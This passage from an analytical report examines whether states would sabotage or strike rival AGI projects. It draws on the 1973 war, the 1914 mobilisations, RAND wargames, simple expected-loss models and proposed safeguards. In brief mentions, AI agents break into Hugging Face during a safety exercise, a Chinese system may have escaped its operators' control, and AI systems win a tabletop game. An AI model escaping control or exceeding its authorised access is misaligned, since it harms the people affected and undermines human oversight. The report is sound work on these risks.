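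King Hussein of Jordan came secretly to Israel to warn its prime minister, Golda Meir. Center for Israel Education (2014) describes further warnings from several sources on 4 and 5 October. American analysts were no more alarmed than Israeli ones. On 3 October the Pentagon's intelligence agency called the Syrian troop movements and Egyptian readiness coincidental, according to the OSD Historical Office's official history. The State Department's intelligence chief later complained that the Israelis had brainwashed themselves and then the Americans, so two governments that share an assessment may be repeating the same mistake.

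Early on 6 October, Ashraf Marwan, a well-connected Egyptian who spied for Israel, warned that the war would begin that day. When Meir's ministers met at 8:05 am, Elazar asked for a large mobilisation and a first air strike. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed both. According to minutes reported by Ynetnews, he feared others would call Israel the aggressor, while Meir said of a first strike that "the heart is tempted".

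Meir approved the larger mobilisation but in effect decided against the strike, because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* and Tsoref's *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* both give this reason. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel appear to have started a war. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 pm.

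Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days. On the Golan, fewer than 200 Israeli tanks faced well over 1,000 Syrian ones. Tens of thousands of Egyptian soldiers crossed the Suez Canal, where a few hundred Israelis held the forts along the bank. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. But Israel's late mobilisation caused much of the early damage, and a first strike might not have prevented it. Elazar's proposed strike would probably have hit only Syria. When the air force attacked Syria's anti-aircraft missiles the next day, it lost six aircraft and destroyed one missile battery.

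Meir's decision not to strike first gave Israel a strong claim to American help, and a large airlift of weapons began on 14 October. Washington also had Cold War reasons to keep Soviet-armed states from defeating Israel, so it might have sent weapons even if Israel had struck first.

In the strike condition, *p* is the chance that the rival attacks. It was close to 1 on the morning of 6 October 1973 and much lower on 5 June 1967, yet Israel struck first only in 1967. Much of the difference is that a strike could have achieved more in 1967. Egypt's aircraft were exposed then, but by 1973 Egypt and Syria had dense missile defences, and Sinai gave Israel room to absorb an attack. With invented numbers, if *p* was 0.4 and *b* was 80 in 1967, a strike that averted 80 per cent of the danger would have cut the expected loss by 25.6. If *p* was 0.95 and *b* was 50 in 1973, a strike that averted 20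 per cent would have cut it by only 9.5. If the strike itself caused a loss of 20, Israel would have attacked in 1967 and waited in 1973. Its dependence on American weapons made striking even less attractive in 1973.

Nasser in 1967 and Meir in 1973 both accepted the risks of letting the other side strike first because they did not want to be blamed for starting the war. Neither could have hidden who started it, whereas a saboteur of an AI project might be able to hide their role.

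### The alert of 24–25 October

By 24 October Israeli forces had crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded an Egyptian army, despite a ceasefire. That evening the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Kissinger and other officials met at the White House while President Nixon slept. Shortly before midnight they put American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert level, Defcon III.

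Soviet leaders decided not to raise their own nuclear alert in response to the American one. Egypt stopped asking for American and Soviet troops, and the UN sent a force that included neither. The United States soon began to lower its alert. In Schelling's model, two sides' fears compound only if each responds strongly to the other's, and here the Soviet Union barely responded. Both superpowers had missiles on submarines, so Soviet leaders lost little by waiting to see what the Americans would do.

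American and Soviet warships in the Mediterranean had a smaller margin for error, because either fleet might have sunk much of the other by firing its missiles first. The alert also annoyed America's allies, and documents published by the National Security Archive record complaints within NATO that Washington had given them no advance notice.

### How rare preemptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the war of 1967. He counted a war as preemptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. One reason he gives for the low number is that striking first can harm the attacker politically, as Meir's decision illustrates.

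The count depends heavily on how researchers classify a few complicated wars. Copeland regards Germany's war in 1914 as preventive, and Israel's motives in 1967 were mixed. Leaving out both would reduce the total to one war in 67. Preemptive and preventive wars together make up a larger share, between 19 and 33 per cent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, depending on the coding rules. That share is more relevant to MAIM, since a strike on a rival's AI project would usually be preventive.

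A count of wars also leaves out crises in which a government considered attacking first but held back, as Israel did in 1973 before Egypt and Syria attacked. It also doesn't show how often governments avoided a crisis because they feared a surprise attack. A low number of preemptive wars could therefore mean that the temptation to strike first is weak, or that governments know about it and take precautions.

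Even a small first-strike advantage can contribute to a war that researchers would not call preemptive. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that such an advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize, and each would suffer losses worth 15 per cent of the prize in a war. If striking first gave no advantage, each would have an even chance of winning and would expect a war to yield 35 per cent of the prize, so both would accept any division that gave each at least that much. If the side that struck first won 60 per cent of the time, each would expect 45 per cent from striking first, and both would accept only divisions that gave each side between 45 and 55 per cent. If the side that struck first won more than 65 per cent of the time, no division would satisfy both.

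Reiter's finding is a good reason not to assume that every tense AI crisis would end in a strike. It is weaker evidence about covert sabotage, because his data contain only wars, and a state could disable a rival's datacentre several times without starting a war.

### What would count as mobilising an AI project

Reservists do ordinary jobs until their government calls them up. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power that companies use to serve customers. Suppose a company uses 20 per cent of its chips for research and 80 per cent for customers. If it moved half of the customers' chips to research, it could triple its research computing within days without building anything. It would lose revenue every week this lasted, and customers would move to competitors, much as Israel lost its reservists' civilian work every week they stayed mobilised in 1967.

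Other steps could also look like mobilisation:

| Step | Ordinary explanation | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips from customers to research | A large training run before a product launch | Within days, but it keeps what it has learned |
| Cutting outside access to new models | Safety tests, or an effort to stop distillation | Within days |
| Moving researchers to a closed site | Protecting trade secrets | Within weeks or months |
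| Ending publication of research | Keeping ideas from competitors | At any time, but outsiders may suspect that it still hides the best work |
| Building a very large datacentre | Growing demand | Not without abandoning a huge investment |

Companies already do most of these things for commercial reasons, so none is as clear a sign as a red poster calling up reservists.

Several steps at once would be much more suspicious than one only if they were independent signs. In the earlier example of false alarms, two independent warning signs raised the chance of a real bid to 46 per cent, and four would raise it to 93 per cent. But a single product launch might lead a company to move its chips, restrict access, isolate its researchers and stop publishing at the same time. Those four signs together would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

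Detection would also take longer than in 1914. Suppose two equal projects each double their capability every four months, and one secretly speeds up to a doubling every two months. If its rival takes three months to notice, the faster project will by then be about 1.7 times as capable. By Van Evera's measures, AI developers may be able to prepare more secretly than armies could in 1914, and perhaps shift the balance further. But it is much less clear what the leader could do with its advantage than it was in 1914, when Joffre could at least estimate in miles what France would lose by delaying.

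### Where the comparison fails

In 1914, a mobilised army could cross a frontier within days, so each side had some reason to fear an immediate attack. Three months of extra AI research does not by itself give a rival reason to fear one. The rival fears what the project will eventually produce. In this respect, a large AI project is less like Russia's mobilisation in July 1914 than like its plan to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, which had frightened German leaders well before the crisis.

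The saboteurs' preparations, such as planting malicious code in a rival's power stations, are closer to a mobilisation. They are less visible than a mobilising army, and once they are complete, an attack could come within minutes.

Unlike an army, an AI project that could improve its own research might also keep pulling ahead, so the disadvantage of going second could grow throughout the crisis. Russia's army would have reached full strength some weeks after mobilisation, and a slower opponent could then have finished its own preparations.

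Standing down achieves less for the same reason. A reservist who goes home no longer threatens the border, but a company that returns its chips to customers keeps the model it trained on them. A rival could not feel safe until it found out what the project had achieved. Even after an inspection, the developer would still know any better training method it had discovered.

AI projects run for years, so governments should have more time to negotiate than they had in July 1914. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little attention any government gave to the terms of a possible settlement over Serbia. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, made his most serious offer to Germany on 31 July, when news of Russia's general mobilisation was already reaching Berlin. Rivals in AI could prepare their terms much earlier, but if Trachtenberg is right that governments bargain seriously only when war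 looks likely, they might still put off serious bargaining until the last weeks before a takeoff.

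## What wargames and simulations have found

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. In a tabletop exercise, a simple kind of wargame, players take the roles of leaders, hear about a crisis and discuss how to respond. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises.

### Two Moonshots

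In most published games in RAND's Infinite Potential series, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs, then recommend a course of action. Each game lasts about two hours.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six games. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

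Players often wanted to help American companies move faster, through investment and looser energy rules. They also discussed giving the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about how much further to go. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

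Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI work or countering China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

Players who disagree about whether coming first gives a lasting advantage are disagreeing about *w*, the loss in the strike condition if the rival succeeds. In an earlier example, reducing *w* from 100 to 30 was enough to rule out even sabotage. Players with the same intelligence could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different values of *w*, which the intelligence did not cover. But a player who already favours confrontation has a reason to argue that coming first is decisive, so the preference might instead shape the assumption. Asking players for their views before the crisis began would help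 to separate these two explanations.

RAND's summary reports the players' arguments but gives no count of their recommendations. "Countering" China's progress could mean anything from export controls to sabotage, so the six games do not show how often similar groups would choose a strike.

### Cyber Surprise

A second RAND scenario brought players closer to that choice. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the results, RAND ran six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national-security officials.

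The players learn that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair flaws in software. American spies have long had access to Chinese networks, but they start to lose it as LING MAO repairs the flaws they used. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and others cripple networks in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is involved but doesn't prove it. LING MAO might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

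Many players argued for sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it vanished. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting shift in power and thought preventing one could justify risking retaliation. Others suggested stealing the model.

This is the best available evidence that the pressure on saboteurs described earlier can influence experienced people. But much of that pressure comes from the scenario, in which American access disappears within days and major attacks follow almost at once. If access had lasted another year, the players might have used the time to find out what LING MAO could do. They complained that they had little reliable intelligence about the system, or even about how far comparable American models had advanced.

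Doubt about who was responsible affected some options more than others. Sabotaging LING MAO might stop the attacks if Beijing was directing the system or had lost control of it, but would not if a third party was behind them. Retaliating against China made sense only if Beijing was responsible. If Beijing had lost control of the system, Beijing might even have helped to shut it down.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in four games of another scenario. The players' responses were incompatible because they depended on whom each player blamed.

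### Attacks on American AI sites

In a third scenario, China runs a propaganda campaign against the United States that exploits American anger about AI, including anger over lost jobs, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

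Players struggled to decide who was responsible and to choose a response in time for the decision to be useful. Protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and physical attack had become hard to tell apart. Players also thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak.

An attacker who expected such a slow and uncertain response would have less to fear from retaliation, which lowers *a*. Suppose an attacker expects to lose 40 if the victim identifies it in time to matter and 5 if not. Then *a* is 40 if the attacker thinks timely identification is certain, but only 15.5 if it thinks the chance is 30 per cent. The games support Mueller's doubt, described earlier, that governments can deter limited or deniable attacks, but they are not independent evidence because Mueller is one of the report's five authors.

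### Giving the rival a player

In Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise, everyone plays an American official and the designers decide in advance what China does. China cannot react to the players' fear of it, so these games cannot test Schelling's spiral, in which each side becomes more dangerous because the other is frightened.

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that broadly covers relations between states as they develop and use AGI. RAND's newer game, Breakwater, focuses more directly on preventive attack. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), published by RAND in April, describes a game about when competitors might use hacking or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition steadier or more dangerous. RAND calls the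 Breakwater findings initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they can't yet be used to estimate how often a government would attack.

In Intelligence Rising, a game run outside RAND, separate players control governments and AI companies. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years concluded that races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Their conclusions are based on patterns they noticed, which are weaker evidence than a record of every move.

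One five-player game shows how much the result can depend on a single person. The player in charge of China had played before and immediately began making secret, well-funded moves, which eventually gave China a powerful advantage in hacking. Meanwhile, the American players tried to arrange an international agreement to stop the most advanced AI development. This may only show that an experienced player knew secrecy was a good way to win, not that China would hide its work while the United States negotiated.

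The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, also runs tabletop exercises. Only players' impressions of two of them were available for this report. In one, a competent American government that feared losing control of AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, but it could not persuade the United States to stop, or even Brazil to support its proposal, and the AI systems won.

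The difference is plausible, since the leading country has more to offer in return for a pause. An American offer to share the benefits of AI would appeal to a China that expected to lose the race, while China had little to offer an American government that expected to win and did not fear its own systems. The second game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to bargain. Some of those involved thought China should have pushed harder for a deal at the beginning.

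During that game, conventional missiles destroyed datacentres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories more important, because each month's production was a larger share of what remained. As an invented example, if the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added three a month, destroying 60 units would raise a month's production from 3 per cent of the world's stock to 7.5 per cent. An attack meant to slow an AI race could therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

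The games and MIRI's two exercises, described earlier, include examples of sabotage, sprints and negotiation, but the published accounts do not give reliable rates for any of them. The beliefs that seem to have influenced players most were that AGI would bring a lasting advantage, that time was short, and that an opportunity was about to disappear. Some players became more willing to make a deal because they feared losing control of AI.

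### Programs as players

AI programs can play far more wargames than people can. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which programs led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that researchers do not yet know what causes the escalation in such games, and should find out.

A program might escalate because it learned from histories and novels full of wars, because it was instructed to win, or because escalation is a sensible response to a dangerous scenario. Only the last of these would reveal anything about the crisis itself. Running the game 10,000 times would measure the program's behaviour precisely, but the results could still be a poor guide to what a president would do. The results would be more directly relevant if governments began taking advice from similar programs.

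*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) works out which strategies superpowers and middle powers would choose if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement restrained them. Like Burdette and Demelash's scenarios, it relies on reasoning rather than on choices made by players. It assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines which countries prevail, and that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

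These assumptions make prediction easier, but they also settle the most disputed questions in advance. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to protect a weaker state even from a rival with AGI, and Ding expects countries to take years to turn an invention into power. If either is right, a state that falls behind has more choices than this analysis allows for.

### What the designers decide

A paper from CNA, an American research organisation that works with the Navy, divides a wargame into ten elements, including scenario, rules, players and analysis, and examines how each can go wrong. The AGI games may have faults in several of these elements.

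The scenarios begin when a breakthrough has happened or looks close, so a game can help show what players do in such a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. The overall risk of sabotage from such a crisis depends on both. If half of all groups chose sabotage in Cyber Surprise, and the real chance of a similar crisis were 4 per cent, the chance that one would occur and lead to sabotage would be 2 per cent. If the chance of a crisis were 40 per cent, that figure would be 20 per cent.

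The staff papers also affect the result, because players with two hours to talk will probably spend most of that time on the options the papers list. The questions players are asked can have a similar effect. In Cyber Surprise, players repeatedly asked for clearer "playbooks", meaning plans prepared before a crisis. But one purpose of the series is to identify the playbooks players want, so some requests were to be expected.

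Players also don't face the consequences of their choices. Golda Meir decided against a first strike in 1973 largely because she would need American help afterwards. A player who recommends sabotage in a two-hour game may never have to ask an ally for help or explain a blackout to voters. This probably leads players to underestimate the consequences of using force, although a former official playing in front of colleagues might be more cautious than usual.

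The groups are small and there are few of them. Girven counts 52 games and more than 1,400 hours of players' time on the Infinite Potential platform, or about 13 players per two-hour game. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants, about 12 in each. Members of a group influence one another, so six games provide six group decisions, not about 75 independent ones. If three of the six groups chose sabotage, the true rate among similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 per cent.

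Most of the players RAND describes are American analysts, academics and former officials rather than a random sample of leaders, and they may share assumptions about China that Chinese leaders would not recognise. RAND funds the work from its own income and from gifts. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* lists donors that include Good Ventures and Longview, and says that donors have no influence over the findings.

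Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the games are more useful for preparedness. In Cyber Surprise, some players thought of stealing the model while others were arguing about sabotage. In Two Moonshots, players' advice on China depended partly on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and they wanted the government to be able to assess that quickly. A government would do better to discover this need in an exercise than during a crisis.

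Researchers could learn more about causes by changing one assumption at a time. For example, they could tell half the groups that followers will catch up within seven months and the other half that the winner's lead will be permanent. If this change raised the share of groups choosing sabotage from 30 to 70 per cent, they would need roughly 20 to 25 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting it. RAND's 52 games would have been enough for one such comparison, but RAND spread them over nine scenarios, about six games each.

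## Measures that would weaken the temptation to strike or sprint

Karl Mueller's three ways of preventing an attack on an AI project each change a different part of the strike condition, *e*(*pb* + *qw*) > *a*. Protection (denial) lowers *e*, the share of the danger that a strike averts. Threats of retaliation (punishment) raise *a*, the cost of striking. Reassurance lowers the danger, *pb* + *qw*.

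Governments pay for most protection in advance, and an attacker can still pick a weak point they missed. Denial also works poorly against attacks that carry little loss for the attacker. In the example where waiting carries an expected loss of 66, lowering *e* from 80 per cent to 60 is just enough to prevent an open attack that carries a loss of 40. To prevent a hack that carries a loss of 5, the government would have to lower *e* to below 8 per cent.

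Punishment has the opposite weakness, because it depends on identifying the attacker. Mueller therefore recommends better ways of tracing attacks, which strengthen the threat of retaliation without making an innocent rival less safe. Building up retaliatory forces is riskier, since the rival may fear they are meant for a first strike.

Whoever is leading the race can reassure an insecure rival simply by not overselling AGI's military potential, as Mueller advises. This would lower the rival's estimates of *q* and *w* and give it less reason to sprint. But AI companies attract investment by making large claims, and they have more influence than the government over what people expect.

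### MAIM's safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the threat of sabotage but limit the damage it could do. They propose that rivals clarify the escalation ladder, which runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes and wider war, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one.

The stability-instability paradox applies here too, because governments are more willing to use the lower rungs of the escalation ladder when the risk of escalation is lower. Suppose a government sees a 12 per cent chance of its rival gaining a decisive advantage, and sabotage would avert an expected loss of 14.4. The government holds back if it expects losses of 20 from sabotage. If the ladder makes it confident that sabotage will not lead to war, and those expected losses fall to 12, it goes ahead. More frequent sabotage would then give the rival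 a reason to speed up its work or hide it.

Clear limits on dangerous projects would help governments leave ordinary AI services alone. A rival that stayed within the limits would look less dangerous, which would lower *q*, but it could still prepare just within them and then sprint past them.

The three also want large datacentres built far from cities, as nuclear planners did with missile silos. This would save lives in an attack, but it would make a threat of retaliation less credible. Suppose an attacker sees a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear reply if the datacentre is near a city, and 3 per cent if it is in a desert. With the earlier numbers, the attacker's expected loss from an open attack is 56 near the city and 44.8 in the desert. The attack averts a loss of 52.8, so the attacker would strike the datacentre only if it were in the desert. Moving the datacentre has little effect on the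 temptation to sprint.

Inspections could correct a government's exaggerated fears about a rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, which would protect secrets, though they call this speculative. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that ordinary inspections could work. They argue in the Perry World House collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspections would expose both military and commercial secrets. Inspectors might also learn where a strike would do the most damage, which would raise *e*, and their reports could set off the late sprint that Tan predicts.

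Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" whose members would build military AI with distinct hardware or digital markers, so that outsiders could tell it from civilian AI. The markers might ease fears of hidden weapons, but they would not reveal whether a civilian laboratory was close to an intelligence recursion, so they would have little effect on *q*.

### Riding out the transition

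Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race or limit its pace. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

A more resilient industry lowers both *e* for anyone thinking of attacking it and *b*, the American loss from an attack. Effective countermeasures lower *w*, the American loss if a rival gets AGI first. They also weaken the temptation to sprint, because coming second would be less harmful. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma from RAND, raising the value of second place from 20 to more than 60 would let a country hold back as long as its rival did.

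The strategy could backfire if the countermeasures looked like preparations for an attack, as nationwide missile defences did in the Cold War. Companies may also resist paying for backups that make them less efficient.

Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its AI industry and wider society harder to disrupt. It would also keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

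The promise not to attack lowers *p*, so it would help mainly if a government feared that the other side was about to strike, as is true of other ways of calming a crisis. It would do little to ease fear of the rival's project.

The plan to keep investing could also encourage a sprint. If each government wants to be at least level with the other and neither can measure the gap, both may speed up to be safe. Mazarr thinks this danger is manageable because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, none of which would let one country dominate. He accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change this. The signs of acceleration at Anthropic make such a threshold harder to rule out, although faster research could still produce uneven results.

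### Whether resilience protects a bid for dominance

The proposals differ most on hardening AI projects. A hardened project is a less tempting target, but it also gives its owner a safer path to dominance.

Suppose again that waiting carries an expected loss of 26 if the rival does ordinary research and 66 if it makes a bid, and that attacking carries a loss of 40. If the rival's project is exposed and a strike averts 80 per cent of the danger, the government attacks only a bid. Its expected loss is then 53.2, made up of 40 from the attack and 13.2 from the remaining danger. If the rival hardens its project so that a strike averts only half the danger, attacking a bid averts a loss of 33, which is less than the 40 lost by attacking, so the government waits. Hardening therefore prevents the attack but raises the government's expected loss from a bid from 53.2 to 66.

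However, the case for leaving projects exposed depends on good intelligence, because a government may mistake ordinary research for a bid and attack it. That mistake raises its loss from 26 to 45.2. Suppose rivals with exposed projects make a bid 10 per cent of the time. A government that never makes this mistake would prefer hardened projects only if the bid rate then fell below about 7 per cent, which is unlikely because hardening makes bids safer. A government that would mistakenly attack 30 per cent of ordinary projects would prefer hardening as long as the bid rate stayed below about 20 per cent.

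The government can also protect itself instead of relying on its rival's weakness. If it secured its power grid, military networks and missiles well enough to cut *w* from 100 to 50, a bid would carry an expected loss of 36. An open attack on even an exposed project would avert only 28.8 of that loss, too little to justify launching one. The rival's hardening would then matter much less, though it might still frustrate sabotage short of an open attack. The two halves of the Rideout strategy therefore belong together, because a resilient AI industry could shelter a bid, which other countries would have less reason to fear if they were resilient themselves.

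Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying datacentres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, because even rumours of hardening could alarm a rival. They also argue that burying a datacentre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. But if hardening works that badly, it would not protect a bid for AI dominance very well either, which weakens the case for forbidding it.

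Mazarr accepts the trade because he doubts that any single bid could bring total dominance. Frelinger and Mueller also choose resilience. Mueller acknowledges that a government cannot maximize both protection and reassuring vulnerability, but he would still remove obvious weak points. He adds that the American AI industry is so large and varied that it would be hard to make vulnerable on purpose. China's is more centrally controlled, so an agreement to stay vulnerable might bind the two countries unequally.

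A rival could also see resilience as a way of winning. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) finds that even small advantages in coping with AI accidents could grow into decisive competitive advantages over time. If so, a programme meant to reassure China that America did not need to strike first might convince it that America was preparing for a long race. That fear would be reduced if both sides built resilience at a similar pace.

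### Sharing the prize

A government has less reason to race if the loser also benefits. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes a treaty that guarantees the second country a share of the gains from safe AGI. The table uses the earlier example, in which deployment costs 10 and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe:

| Loser's share | Value of AGI above which deploying first beats letting the rival do so |
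|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| 20 per cent | 21 |
| 40 per cent | 62.5 |
| 50 per cent | No value is high enough |

If each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, a 40 per cent share eliminates the suicide region, so neither government would deploy an AGI that it expected to bring it a loss. If each would lose 1,000, the share would have to be about 49 per cent.

An equal split could delay even a safe AGI, because each government would prefer the other to pay for deploying it. Tan is willing to accept delay, since people can recover from late benefits but not from global ruin. More seriously, sharing the technology itself could help the loser build weapons.

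Sharing also lowers *w* and, like rapid diffusion, discourages open attacks more than sabotage. Suppose a promised share would cut the follower's loss from 100 to 40. With *q* at 60 per cent, the follower would give up an open attack if it thought the promise had at least a 45 per cent chance of being kept.

The obvious difficulty is the commitment problem, since the winner would owe the most when the loser was least able to make it pay. Tan suggests a partial model in a separate proposal. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian and lose it if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. To make each developer fully account for the damage to both countries, the deposit would have to be twice the loss a catastrophe would cause each country. Tan admits that nobody could deposit enough to cover global ruin, but smaller sums would still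 discourage some unsafe deployments.

Governments could back a promise to share in the same way, perhaps by placing chips or money in a third country before anyone wins. But a state with a decisive advantage might seize the deposit, or be rich enough that losing it would not matter.

Mueller says that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. The leader could therefore share benefits throughout the race in return for concessions such as access for inspections. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* shows why repetition might matter. Its model predicts mutual sabotage when two countries choose only once, even though cooperation would bring both more growth. Later versions of the model include repeated choices.

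Repetition could support a promise to share. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to the leader and breaking the deal brings a single gain of 30. If the follower has a 90 per cent chance each year of remaining able to punish a breach, the leader's expected future benefits from cooperation are worth 90, so it keeps the deal. If that chance is 20 per cent, they are worth only 2.5, so it breaks the deal. Secure nuclear forces would help the follower keep its ability to punish. The promise is therefore easiest to believe when AGI would not be decisive, although the follower also needs it least in that case.

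### What governments and companies have done

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a recent case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect Washington. A quick and believable warning would lower *p*. Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game might have found this if they could have asked whether Beijing had lost control of its system. But a saboteur could use the channel to pass off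 an attack as an accident, which would lower *a*.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Neither step would limit how fast a company could develop AI, so the channel does little about *q* or the temptation to sprint.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to use the promised talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models, as well as to discuss emergencies, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could give each government a more accurate idea of what a model can do, if both also share the results.

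Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of talks due by November.

Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed never to let AI launch major military operations without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. If both sides kept to the agreement, it would reduce the risk of an attack caused by a faulty system but would not restrict AI research. Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, which could deepen Beijing's fear of falling permanently behind.

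Calls to slow development, like those from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in September, come closer to addressing the main source of danger. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against handing society over to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path". VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

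Slowing down together would lower *q* for both countries and give them more time to check each other's intentions, but if only one slowed down, the temptation to strike might just move from its rival to itself. In the running example, a government attacks openly once it puts its rival's chance of a decisive advantage above 44 per cent. If American companies slowed down alone, Beijing might lower its estimate of America's chance from 50 per cent to 35 and no longer want to attack, while Washington might raise its estimate of China's chance from 35 per cent to 50 and start wanting to.

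For now, Beijing has little reason to expect an American slowdown. Trump has said he opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, and Bessent still describes America's lead as its best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
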